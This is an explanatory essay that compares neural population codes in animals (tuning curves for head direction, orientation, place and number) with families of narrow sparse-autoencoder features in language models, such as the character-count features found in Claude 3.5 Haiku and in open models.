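# Population codes in neuroscience as a guide to families of narrow features in neural networks

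## Tuned neurons, narrow features and the question of a shorter description

In a population code, many units together represent the value of a quantity. Neuroscientists developed the idea to describe neurons. Animal brains contain groups of cells that respond to the direction of the head, the tilt of an edge or the number of objects in view. Each cell in a group responds to its own limited range of values, which overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. Researchers have found groups of components in artificial neural networks that follow much the same pattern. Neuroscientists usually describe such a group briefly, as one variable plus a few rules, whereas the common tools for artificial networks list the components one by one.

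### A neuron and a feature with the same kind of curve

Neurons send signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. In *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats*, Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990) measured how the firing rate of single cells depends on where a rat is facing. They lowered fine wires into the postsubiculum, a region near the hippocampus, and let the rat hunt for food pellets in a grey cylinder while a camera tracked two small lights on its head sixty times a second. They sorted the 28,800 samples from an eight-minute session into 6° bins by head direction, then divided the number of spikes in each bin by the time the rat had spent facing that way.

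The rates rise and fall roughly in the shape of a triangle. For one typical cell the triangle peaks at 118.5°, measured against a fixed direction in the room, with 80.2 spikes per second, and it reaches zero at 63.5° on one side and 164.6° on the other. (Outside that range the cell kept up a background of about 6 spikes per second, the highest among the 24 cells that Taube and colleagues analysed in detail. Most stayed below one.)

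In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. A language model predicts how a text continues, and when the text has lines of fixed width, it also has to predict the line breaks from the text alone. For now, we can define the model's features as quantities computed from its internal state that are zero for most inputs. One of these features is active when the current line has reached about 35 to 55 characters. To study such features, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a body of prose, put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and averaged each feature's activity at each character count.

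Both procedures produce a tuning curve: the average response of a unit, whether neuron or feature, as a function of the value of a variable. In symbols,

f(θ) = E[r | θ],

where θ is the value, r is the response, and E[r | θ] is the average of r over all occasions on which the variable has the value θ. The value at which the curve peaks is the unit's preferred value. Its width is the extent of the range with a raised response, 101.1° for the cell and some 20 characters for the feature. Many authors give the standard deviation of a fitted bell curve instead, which is a smaller number for the same curve.

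A neuron's response to a stimulus varies around its average. In an example from Pouget and colleagues (2000), a neuron that averages 20 spikes per second for some stimulus may fire at 18 on one occasion and 22 on another. They attribute this variation partly to aspects of the stimulus that the experimenter does not control and partly to the neuron itself. A feature's activity varies only for the first reason, because the same text always produces the same activity. Any scatter at a count of 45 therefore comes from other differences between the texts.

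The term "preferred value" can also mislead readers into thinking that the unit stands for that value. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated which values a neuron with a bell-shaped curve conveys best. With little noise, these values lie on the steep flanks of the curve, where a small change in the value changes the rate most. They move to the peak only when noise is strong. The preferred value is a convenient label for a curve, but it need not summarize what the neuron contributes.

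### From one unit to a bank

The firing rate of a single tuned neuron can leave the stimulus ambiguous. If the cell above fires at 40 spikes per second, half its peak, the rat may be facing 91° or about 142°, because the tuning curve passes through that rate twice. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point to the same ambiguity in neurons tuned to orientation. Using more neurons resolves it. For example, a second cell with a preferred direction of 160° would fire strongly at 142° and hardly at all at 91°.

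A bank is a set of units whose overlapping tuning curves together cover the range of one variable, and covering a range with localized, overlapping curves is called tiling. The 24 head-direction cells tile the range of headings. Their preferred directions show no tendency to cluster, and the average cell has a raised rate over 83.4°, so an arbitrary direction falls within the range of five or six of them. The cells came from seven rats, so they are a sample of what a bank looks like and were not recorded together as a single bank. Blair and Sharp (1995), who recorded such cells in both the postsubiculum and the thalamus, describe the population as providing a continuous signal of heading although each cell has its own direction. A population code is joint in the sense that the pattern across the bank represents the value.

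A bank can be compared with two simpler schemes. The first gives every value its own unit, so character counts from 1 to 150 would need 150 units, each active at a single count. The value is easy to read from the active unit, but every added value needs another unit, and the activity doesn't show that 42 is close to 43 and far from 140. In a language model, the equivalent is a separate perpendicular direction for each count. Gurnee and colleagues call this inefficient and add that it would not be robust to errors in the model's own estimate.

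The other scheme uses a single unit whose activity grows with the value, like the column of a thermometer. Brains contain such units. Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, names single-peaked curves and steadily rising or falling curves as the two general types that experimenters commonly observe. Because of noise, the activities for neighbouring counts must differ by some minimum step to be told apart, so a unit that represents 150 counts needs a very large span of activity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a large span is a particular problem for a language model of the usual design, which repeatedly rescales its internal state. The scheme also suits angles poorly, because 359° and 0° are neighbours but a growing quantity puts them at opposite ends. A bank needs fewer units than the first scheme and less range than the second, because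 the relative activity of neighbouring units can indicate values between their peaks.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

An experimenter can point an electrode at a neuron. Features need more explanation, because someone has to construct them.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation vector for each one, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Single entries of the vector are rarely the right things to study, because the network can represent a quantity along any direction in the vector space, spread across all the entries.

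A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rebuilds each activation vector from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

z = ReLU(xW), and then x̂ = zD.

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W and sets every negative result to zero (ReLU). The result, z, is the sparse code, a list much longer than x in which nearly all entries are zero. Each nonzero entry of z then scales one row of the matrix D, and the sum of these scaled rows is the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts W and D to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small while limiting the number or total size of the nonzero entries. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with codes 8 or 16 times as long as the activation vector and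 sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256.

Each entry of z is one feature. Its activity is analogous to a neuron's firing rate, so it can have a tuning curve. The matching row of D is the feature's dictionary vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active. The 35-to-55-character feature comes from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns one dictionary for several layers together.

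A narrow feature is one that responds only to a small range of values or contexts, and a feature family is a group of narrow features that tile one variable. As a variable such as the character count changes, the activation vectors trace a curve, which researchers call a feature manifold (with two variables, it would be a surface). An SAE can use only a few features at a time, and it can meet that limit by assigning a different feature to each stretch of the curve, so we should expect SAEs to produce families. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the concern that an SAE may reduce its error by tiling a curve in this way instead of learning rarer features. The paper also uses "feature" more broadly, to mean anything that occupies its own small subspace of one or more dimensions. In that sense the character count is a single feature,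 which the SAE has split into narrow ones.

So part of what a family looks like may come from the SAE. Bhalla and colleagues note that SAEs trained from different starting points can divide the same curve in different, equally valid ways. They also found that SAEs seldom tile a curve cleanly and usually mix narrow features with broader, partly redundant ones. Neurons also differ between animals, but an animal's neurons do not depend on the settings of the recording equipment.

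### How many numbers a bank needs

Suppose an SAE finds 100 narrow features, and a catalogue lists each as a separate fact about the network. If the features tile one variable, most of the entries may follow from the variable, the shape of one curve, and a rule for where copies of that curve are centered along the variable.

The saving is easy to count. Write the tuning curve of unit i as

f_i(θ) = a_i · g((θ − c_i) / w_i),

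where g is a fixed shape such as a triangle or a bell, and c_i, w_i and a_i are the unit's centre, width and height. With separate values for every unit, 100 units take 300 numbers. That is already an economy, because the raw curves, measured in 60 bins each as for the rats, would take 6,000. In what Pouget and colleagues describe as the standard model, all cells share one curve and differ only in preferred direction. If the centres also lie at equal distances, so that c_i = c_0 + iΔ, then four numbers describe the whole bank: a height, a width, a first centre and a spacing. They would still be four with a thousand units.

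Equal spacing is one possible rule. Another makes each centre a fixed multiple of the one before, with widths that grow in proportion, and also takes four numbers. The character-count features do get wider towards longer lines. Each unit that breaks the rule needs its own entry with an index, a centre, a width and a height. With 74 exceptions, the total is back at 300 numbers, so using the rule no longer shortens the description.

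| Description of 100 units with one-peaked curves | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Every curve in 60 bins | 6,000 |
| One shape; separate centres, widths and heights | 300 |
| One shape and width; separate centres and heights | 201 |
| One shape, width and height; equal spacing | 4 |
| The same, with ten exceptions | 44 |

Real head-direction cells belong nearer the third row than the fourth. Taube and colleagues report that their curves vary mainly in preferred direction and peak rate, with peak rates from about 6 to 115 spikes per second. The widths also vary somewhat, from 57° to 118°. An even spread of preferred directions across the population does not mean that they are equally spaced, and it leaves open which cell prefers which direction. The distribution of centres, widths and heights is enough to work out roughly how well a large bank represents a heading, but not to predict which heading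 will suffer if a particular cell dies.

Another difficulty in artificial networks is that some features have several peaks, so no single-peaked template fits them. For the years of a century, Bhalla and colleagues found features that respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that represent the decade. A short description may still exist, with one template for the digit and one for the decade, but it would have two variables.

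The count also leaves out the words needed to define the variable itself. "Characters since the last line break" takes only a few words because people already have the concept and a program can compute it. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the needless complication that remains when someone understands the network correctly but stops at the catalogue of features. Describing the curve directly reduced that tax for character counts. They concede that the work took a lot of researchers' time, and that it becomes hard to do properly when nobody knows how to quantify the variable.

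### Three claims that need separate evidence

The claim that "these 100 features are really one variable" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The weakest claim is that the bank can be read as one variable. This means that a readout, a rule that estimates the variable's value from the bank's responses, works on data not used to fit it. A strong version of the claim also requires the value to account for most of what the units do. Head-direction cells come close, since the rat's location had little effect on their firing and its behaviour had none that the experimenters could see. But a successful readout shows only that an observer can recover the information, and the rest of the network may not use it.

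A stronger claim is that the network uses the whole family of features as one variable. To test this, researchers replace the pattern for one value with the pattern for another and check whether the network behaves as if the value had changed. Gurnee and colleagues did this with character counts and shifted the model's predictions of line breaks. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the average for "Wednesday" towards the average for "Thursday", and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly as they did so. They suggest that changing a single feature often works badly because it pushes the activation vector off the curve, to a point that corresponds to no value. If so, a failed intervention on one narrow feature is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the whole family as one variable.

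The third claim concerns connections. If each of 100 units connects to every other and to itself, there are 10,000 connection strengths. If the strength depends only on the distance between two units' preferred values, then 100 numbers are enough for evenly spaced units on a circle, and a simple formula may replace even those. Ring attractors, the classic models of head direction, assume this regularity. Regular tuning curves do not establish it, because irregular wiring can also produce them. Kriegeskorte and Wei similarly warn that a tuning curve is a descriptive tool, and that treating it as a mechanism draws attention away from the context and network dynamics that also shape a neuron's activity. SAE features have no connections of their own, so a researcher has to calculate the connections between them from the dictionary and the model's weights. Any regularity or irregularity in the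 result may partly reflect how the SAE divided the curve.

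## How neurons are tuned to orientation, head direction, place and number

The shape of a tuning curve depends partly on the neuron and partly on how the experimenter built the curve. Binning, smoothing and the choice of cells can widen a curve or produce a peak, so it helps to know how the experimenters used them before comparing tuning curves for orientation, head direction, place and number.

### Building a tuning curve

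Duszkiewicz, Orhan and colleagues (2024), in *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, recorded from the postsubiculum of mice, the same region in which Taube and colleagues studied head-direction cells in rats. They too divided spikes by time in each bin, but with 360 bins of 1°:

f_k = n_k / T_k,

where n_k is the number of spikes in bin k and T_k is the time in seconds. Without the division, any direction that the mouse happened to face for a long time would look like a preferred direction. Finally they smoothed the curve, which means replacing the rate in each bin with a weighted average of that bin and its neighbours. Their weights followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°.

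Narrow bins need a lot of data. In the eight-minute sessions of Taube and colleagues, each 6° bin had eight seconds of data on average. When they computed separate curves for twelve parts of the cylinder, they had only about 40 seconds for each, so they widened the bins to 18°.

Wide bins also make the peak come out too low, because the bin that contains the tip of the curve takes in lower rates on either side. Taube and colleagues estimate the loss at (3/8)SW, where S is the slope of the curve's sides and W is the bin width. For their cells this averaged about 2 spikes per second. Smoothing has the same effect. On a triangular curve, a bell-shaped window with standard deviation σ lowers the tip by about 0.8Sσ, so the 3° window in the mouse study blunts a peak about as much as 6° bins do. Laboratories also use different bins and smoothing windows. *Activity dependent feedback inhibition may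 maintain head direction signals in mouse presubiculum*, for example, combines 3° bins with a 14.5° smoothing window. A difference of a few degrees between two published widths may therefore come from these settings alone.

Any finite recording produces a tuning curve with bumps, even if the cell's firing doesn't depend on the variable. Duszkiewicz and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They computed two curves from separate halves of the recording to see whether they agreed. They also reversed the head directions in time and left the spikes unchanged. This preserves the timing patterns within the spikes and within the head movements but breaks the relation between the two, so any remaining tuning is due to chance.

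A cell's tuning curve can look the same in both halves of a session even if the cell never had that shape at any one moment. Some cells in the retrosplenial cortex, another part of the head-direction system, have curves with two opposite peaks. Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network*, mention that such a cell might have a single preferred direction that switches back and forth. If the switching happens throughout the session, both halves will show two peaks.

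### How the choice of cells affects the curves

Taube and colleagues first watched the rat while they monitored a cell's spikes, and started a formal recording only if the firing seemed to follow the rat's direction or location. They classified 61 of 239 cells as head-direction cells because each fired rapidly only when the rat's head pointed in one direction. Their finding that head-direction cells have a single peak therefore follows partly from the definition.

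Duszkiewicz and colleagues wanted a criterion that did not assume a single peak. They used the information that a spike carries about head direction, in bits:

I = Σ_k p_k (f_k / f̄) log₂(f_k / f̄),

where p_k is the fraction of time spent in bin k and f̄ is the cell's average rate. A flat curve scores zero. A cell that fires steadily over one quarter of the circle and is silent elsewhere scores 2 bits, and so does a cell that fires over two separate eighths, because the formula ignores where the active bins lie. To count as a head-direction cell, a neuron had to score higher than 99% of the time-reversed curves, which put the threshold at 0.2 bits. That is fairly lenient. A cell that fires slightly more than three times as fast in one half of the circle as in the other would pass.

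By this criterion, 1,602 of 1,835 excitatory cells (neurons that make other neurons more likely to fire), or 87%, were head-direction cells, compared with 26% for Taube and colleagues. The two studies differ in species, criterion and which cells they counted. The 87% excludes inhibitory neurons, and the experimenters had adjusted the depth of their probes until sharply tuned cells lined the whole length. *Influences of photic stress on postsubicular head‐directional processing* reports 65 of 230 neurons (28%) using another method, which groups cells by how strongly their firing correlates with direction and with location. All three percentages therefore depend partly on which cells were counted and how they were classified.

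Selection can produce an apparent bank of tuned neurons even when none of them are tuned. Suppose an experimenter shows displays of one to five dots to neurons that don't respond to number. Noise will still make one of the five average rates the highest for each neuron, and the experimenter labels that number as preferred. If the experimenter then averages the neurons with the same label, the resulting curve peaks at that label, and the five curves together cover the range. With bell-shaped noise, the peak is on average about 1.2 standard errors above the neuron's mean rate.

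A significance test removes most untuned neurons, but those that pass have exaggerated peaks. It is safer to choose each neuron's preferred number from half of the trials and draw its tuning curve from the other half. The peaks of untuned neurons then disappear, and those of tuned neurons shrink to their true height.

### Orientation

The orientation of a line repeats every 180°, so the bank of neurons tuned to it covers half a circle. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of anaesthetised cats. They shone spots and slits of light into the eyes to map each cell's receptive field, the area of the retina in which light changes the cell's firing. One cell fired strongly when a vertical slit, 1° wide and 8° long, crossed the centre of its field, but a horizontal slit in the same place had no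 effect. As they turned the slit towards vertical, responses appeared and quickly rose to a maximum.

The layout of the field explains this. Light on a vertical strip in the middle excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit of light covered mostly the strip, while a horizontal slit covered a small part of the strip and larger parts of the flanks, so excitation and inhibition cancelled. Hubel and Wiesel found fields with vertical, horizontal and oblique axes. They studied 45 cells in depth, for two to nine hours each. That sample is enough to establish the tuning, but not to measure how evenly a bank of cells covers the range of orientations.

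Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, measured 308 cells in monkeys. They showed the monkeys drifting stripes at orientations 15° or 20° apart and averaged each cell's response to each orientation over four seconds. They defined a cell's tuning width as half the width of its response curve at 71% (1/√2) of the peak height. The median tuning width was 23.5°.

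That figure is a half-width at 71% of the curve's height, whereas the 83.4° for the average head-direction cell is the full width at the base of a triangle. At 71% of its height, that triangle has a half-width of about 12°. Orientation curves are therefore about twice as wide in degrees, and nearly four times as wide relative to the range of possible angles. Part of this width comes from the procedure, because Ringach and colleagues tested widely spaced orientations and smoothed the curves before measuring them.

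They also measured how much a cell responds away from its peak. Draw an arrow for each tested orientation θ_k, pointing at twice the angle so that 0° and 180° coincide, and make its length equal to the firing rate r_k. Then add the arrows tip to tail. The circular variance is

V = 1 − |Σ_k r_k e^{2iθ_k}| / Σ_k r_k.

V is 0 for a cell that responds to a single orientation and 1 for a cell that responds equally to all of them. In V1 the values are spread widely between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.61. Two cells with the same width near the peak can have very different values because one has a baseline, meaning that it fires at every orientation. For a triangular curve with the median width and no baseline, V would be about 0.50. A single template with a centre, a width and a height does not describe these cells well. Many also need a baseline, and both baselines and widths vary too much to be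 fixed at one value across the bank.

Neurons cover orientations unevenly, at least in some species. In cats and ferrets, more V1 neurons prefer horizontal and vertical lines than oblique ones, and some recordings also show narrower tuning curves for those neurons. The evidence from macaques conflicts, perhaps partly because of small samples, since the preferences of a few dozen cells can look clustered by chance. *Oblique effect in visual area 2 of macaque monkeys* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2014) compared V1 with the next visual area, V2, and found a clear disadvantage for oblique orientations only in V2. This disadvantage was stronger among neurons that preferred fine patterns. Neurons can therefore cover the same variable evenly in one area and unevenly in the next.

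### Head direction

Of the four banks, the head-direction bank comes closest to being a set of copies of one curve at different positions, although the copies are not exact. The two sides of a curve can have different slopes, with ratios from 0.67 to 1.67 in Taube and colleagues' sample of 24 cells, but neither side is steeper on average. Cells with higher peak rates also tend to have somewhat wider curves. A cell's position in the tissue does not predict its preferred direction. In two cases a single electrode picked up two head-direction cells at once, and their preferred directions differed by 96° in one pair and 150° in the other.

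Taube and colleagues tested whether the preferred directions of 24 cells were evenly spread by averaging arrows of length one, each pointing in one cell's preferred direction. The average had a length of 0.045, close to the zero that a perfectly even spread would give. With only 24 cells, however, the length would have to exceed about 0.35 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In a population with an average of that length, the most common direction could be more than five times as frequent as the least common. The test also misses some uneven patterns, such as equal clusters at north, east, south and west, which would cancel and give a length of zero. The result therefore rules out little beyond a strong preference for one side of the room.

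Inhibitory neurons in the same region are tuned very differently. Duszkiewicz and colleagues analysed 427 fast-spiking cells, the most common type of inhibitory neuron in the cortex, without requiring a minimum score. Many had tuning curves with two or three peaks, often spaced regularly around the circle. To compare these with the curves of ordinary head-direction cells, they wrote each curve as a sum of sine waves with one, two, three or more peaks per turn. In a head-direction cell, the waves line up at the preferred direction and largely cancel elsewhere, which leaves a single peak. In a fast-spiking cell, one wave often dominates, or several combine without lining up.

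Nevertheless, the average strengths of the waves across all the fast-spiking cells match those of the head-direction cells around them. Duszkiewicz and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation in which each output cell adds up input from head-direction cells through random connections. The standard deviation of the connection strengths had to be larger than their mean, because nearly equal connections give every output cell much the same curve. The researchers' estimates of real connection strengths fall in the required range.

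A readout can recover the mouse's heading from the joint activity of these inhibitory cells, even though they do not tile the circle with localized tuning curves. An experimenter who keeps only single-peaked cells would miss them. A tuning-curve template and a list of centres describe each head-direction cell, whereas a model with random connections reproduces the mixture of tuning-curve shapes among the inhibitory cells but does not predict the shape of any particular cell's curve.

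### Place

In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. These neurons are now called place cells, and the region where one fires is its place field. Early experiments used mazes, where a rat follows a few paths. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts that Muller, Kubie and Ranck instead used an open arena with high walls and dropped in small food pellets at random spots. The rats chased the pellets across the whole floor, which showed the shape and extent of the fields much more clearly.

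Place tuning is measured in the same way as head-direction tuning, except that the bins are squares on the floor and each gets less data. If a rat spends eight minutes in an arena with 400 squares, it spends an average of 1.2 seconds in each. Taube and colleagues needed four such sessions to map location separately for eight ranges of head direction, and even then they had only about 0.6 seconds of data for each combination of square and direction range.

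In a small arena, a place cell often has one roughly hill-shaped field, and the fields of many cells together cover the floor. But when Eliav and colleagues (2021) recorded from bats flying through a 200-metre tunnel, they found that single cells had several fields of very different sizes. Such a cell has no single preferred position or field width. Recordings from a short stretch of the tunnel could have shown only one of a cell's fields, so the one-field picture may partly result from the small size of laboratory arenas.

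Irregular fields can still follow a simple statistical rule. Mainali, Azeredo da Silveira and Burak model each cell's input as a random but smooth landscape. The cell fires wherever the landscape rises above a threshold, and each of these regions is a field. The model produces both wide and narrow fields in the same cell without a separate mechanism for size, and it fits measurements from bats and rodents.

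The rule is easy to work out for a tunnel. Let the input have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let its correlation between two points a distance x apart be exp(−x²/2ℓ²), and let the threshold be h. Then the average number of fields per metre is

exp(−h²/2) / (2πℓ),

and the fraction of the tunnel inside fields is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds h. For illustration, take ℓ = 5 metres and h = 1.5. A cell then has on average about two fields in 200 metres, with an average length of about 6.5 metres. Two numbers thus predict how many fields to expect and how much of the space they cover, for a bank of any size. They do not predict where a given cell will fire, and that still takes a separate list for every cell.

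Place fields can also repeat, with a place cell firing at the same spot in each of several similar compartments in a building. *Lesions of the Head Direction Cell System Increase Hippocampal Place Field Repetition* concludes that head-direction signals help the hippocampus tell apart compartments that face different ways. Place cells may therefore depend on head-direction cells to distinguish places that otherwise look alike.

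### Number

Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002) showed monkeys a display of one to five dots, then a second display after a short delay. The monkeys had to judge whether both displays had the same number of dots. The experimenters varied the size and arrangement of the dots so that the monkeys could not solve the task by appearance alone. Some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, fired most for one number and progressively less for numbers further from it. Each neuron's tuning curve is its average firing rate for each number. These curves are simpler to build than those for head direction because the experimenter chooses the number on every trial, so there is no need to correct for unequal time spent at each value.

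The curves are wider for larger numbers. They are also lopsided, with a longer slope on the side of the larger numbers. Nieder and Miller (2003) found that both irregularities largely disappear on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. In symbols, a neuron with preferred number c has roughly the curve

f(n) = a · exp(−(log n − log c)² / 2σ²),

with the same σ for different neurons. A neuron that prefers 4 would then respond equally to 2 and to 8, since one is half and the other double, although 8 is twice as far from 4 on an ordinary scale. One width replaces a list of widths, provided that the scale is right. (Efficient coding offers an explanation for the logarithm.)

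If an experiment tests numbers only up to five, a neuron whose firing rate keeps rising with number will respond most to five, and an experimenter who labels neurons by their best number will record it as preferring five. Only tests with larger numbers can show whether the rate falls again. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys whose firing rises or falls steadily with number. Single-peaked and steadily changing curves for number may therefore occur in different parts of the same brain, and some published peaks at the edge of a tested range may come from neurons whose firing changes steadily.

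Human recordings come from patients who have electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. Kutter and colleagues (2018) found neurons tuned to number in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, both for dots and for written numerals. In 2023 they found that the tuning changed at around four, the largest number of items people can usually recognize without counting. Neurons that prefer small numbers are more sharply tuned, and above four the tuning becomes less selective as numbers grow. A single logarithmic rule may therefore fit the larger numbers better than the smallest ones.

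### Several variables, new rooms and later days

A tuning curve for one variable averages over everything else that affects the cell. If a cell responds to head direction θ and location x, the curve for direction is

f(θ) = Σ_x p(x | θ) f(θ, x),

where p(x | θ) is how often the animal is at x when it faces θ. This average can mislead if the variables go together. A rat cannot face the centre of the cylinder with its head right against the wall, because its body would have to stick through the wall. A cell that responds only to a spot beside the wall would therefore appear to have some tuning to direction.

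Taube and colleagues tested for an effect of location and detected one in only one of the 13 cells with enough data. But they had selected those cells for their directional firing. *Influences of photic stress on postsubicular head‐directional processing* starts from a broader sample and reports that location and head direction are both prominent influences on firing in the region.

Neurons that respond to several variables at once have mixed selectivity. It matters whether the effects simply add. Suppose a cell responds to two variables that can each be 0 or 1, and write r(a, b) for its rate. If the effects add, then

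r(0,0) + r(1,1) = r(0,1) + r(1,0).

Every weighted sum of such cells obeys the same equation, so none can be high when the variables match and low when they differ. If the effect of one variable depends on the other, the equation fails and such a weighted sum becomes possible. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found much of this non-additive mixing in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during a memory task. They argue that it lets downstream neurons pick out many combinations of the variables, and they found that the population distinguished fewer combinations on trials where the monkeys made mistakes. Separate tuning curves for each variable would miss the non-additive part of the response.

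Tuning also depends on the surroundings. When a rat moves to a different room, its place cells often change their fields, which is called remapping. A cell may stop firing or fire in an unrelated place, and two cells with neighbouring fields in one room may have fields far apart in the other.

Head-direction cells change in a simpler way than place cells. Duszkiewicz and colleagues put mice on a small platform in the dark and repeatedly switched a light pattern between two adjacent walls. In the episodes where the switch shifted the mouse's sense of direction, the tuning curves of the head-direction cells and of the irregular inhibitory cells rotated together. A single angle describes this change for the entire population, while remapping in the hippocampus can require a new list of place fields for every room.

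The banks also differ in how stable they are over time. Taube and colleagues found that head direction cells kept the same preferred directions, peak rates and tuning widths for days. In the hippocampus, Ziv and colleagues (2013) followed the same cells in mice for weeks and found that a different, only partly overlapping subset had place fields in a familiar environment each day. The cells that reappeared mostly kept their fields in the same locations, and those cells were enough to estimate the animal's position weeks later.

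## Families of narrow features in artificial networks

Researchers found an early example of a bank by studying an artificial network's neurons one at a time, much as physiologists do. Most later examples consist of SAE features, so it matters whether the network or the SAE produces the tiling.

### Curve detectors in an image network

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. It is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image. One neuron corresponds to a sheet of identical cells in V1, one for each position. Like a firing rate, its activity can't be negative, because it passes through a ReLU.

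In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues studied a small group of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges. They drew artificial curves at many orientations and recorded each neuron's activity, which gives a tuning curve in the same sense as for a cell in a cat's visual cortex. When they rotated photographs that strongly activated one of the neurons, its activity fell and that of the neuron with the next preferred orientation rose. Curve orientations span a full circle, twice the range for straight lines, because an arc turned by 180° bulges the other way.

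The preferred orientations of these neurons leave gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers and found additional curve features, some of which fill the gaps. These features had escaped notice because no single neuron is dedicated to them, and the network apparently represents them with combinations of neurons that also respond to other things. The dedicated neurons are therefore only the most easily found part of the family.

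### Ten features for 150 character counts

Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count family while tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a single line break. The prediction involved the feature for about 35 to 55 characters and an overlapping one for 45 to 65. To look for the rest, they computed tuning curves on their rewrapped prose for the features in a crosscoder dictionary of 10 million, and found ten with smooth curves that varied strongly with the count.

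For most counts, two or sometimes three of the ten features are active. As the count rises, one feature's activity falls while the next one's grows. Later features cover wider ranges than earlier ones. Because the search required smooth curves, it would have missed any irregular count features similar to the inhibitory head-direction cells.

To test how much information about the count the family carries, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after an early layer at each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions account for 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, and within them the averages form a twisting curve. They then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged again. The rebuilt curve stays close to the original, with slight kinks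 near the features' dictionary vectors. They show the match in a plot and describe it in words, but give no percentage that others could compare with their own models.

Ten features don't have to separate all 150 counts if the residual stream barely separates neighboring counts such as 42 and 43. The model's own count is imprecise. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes (simple classifiers that read the residual stream) to identify the count, the typical error was 5 characters.

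The tuning curves are less reliable at high character counts. The texts have 28 line widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. A count of 40 can occur at 23 of these widths, but a count of 140 can occur at only three, and always within ten characters of the limit. The averages at high counts therefore reflect both the count and the nearness of the line's end. Some features do respond to such combinations. Gurnee and colleagues show three that would look like duplicates on a tuning curve for the count alone, because all are active at about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active close to the limit.

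The same model has similar families for the width of the line and for rows and columns in tables. Another family has overlapping features for short, medium and long tokens, but some common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the dictionary partly captures the length of these tokens in features for the tokens themselves. If so, a gap in a family doesn't mean that the network lacks the information.

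### The same search in other models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have looked for the pattern in models that anyone can download. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (T-Tech, 2026) covers models from several developers. It breaks 1,000 web documents into lines of at most 150 characters and fits a linear probe at each layer to predict the count. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in the count that the probe explains.

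| Model | Best layer for the probe | R² | Variation of the averages in three directions | Curve within the span of the SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | Close to the original |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | Close to the original |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | Not tested |
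| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | Less close |

GPT-2 models predict only 12.3% to 19.7% of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8% for Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more than size. The probe's result is not a reliable guide to behaviour. Gemma-3 models predict 63.9% to 75.1% of line breaks correctly, yet the probe explains less than half of the variation in the one Gemma-3 model listed.

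For Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2, the experimenters also ranked SAE features by how much their average activity varied with the count. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features span almost the whole line. This spread is weak evidence by itself, because even an untuned feature's curve has a highest point. The curves' shapes are more informative. Many in Llama and Gemma-2 are hills, such as one that peaks near 62 characters and another near 69. GPT-2's curves are less clean and cluster towards the ends of the line.

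The design cannot distinguish a feature for the character count from one for the remaining space. Every line has the same limit, so 100 characters written always means about 50 left, and the two features would have the same tuning curve. Claude has separate features for the two, and telling them apart requires texts with several line widths. The comparison in the last column is also easier to pass than the one for Claude. It checks only whether the curve lies in the space spanned by the features' dictionary vectors, not how active the features are, so a family could pass even if its activities indicated the wrong count.

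The results differ from those for Claude in two respects. The count is easiest to read from the third layer or later, and three directions are usually enough to describe the curve. In an earlier draft, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, Sinii (2026) announces results contrary to the original but leaves placeholder words where the three differences should be. Sinii is also an author of the T-Tech post, so even a complete draft would not have been an independent replication.

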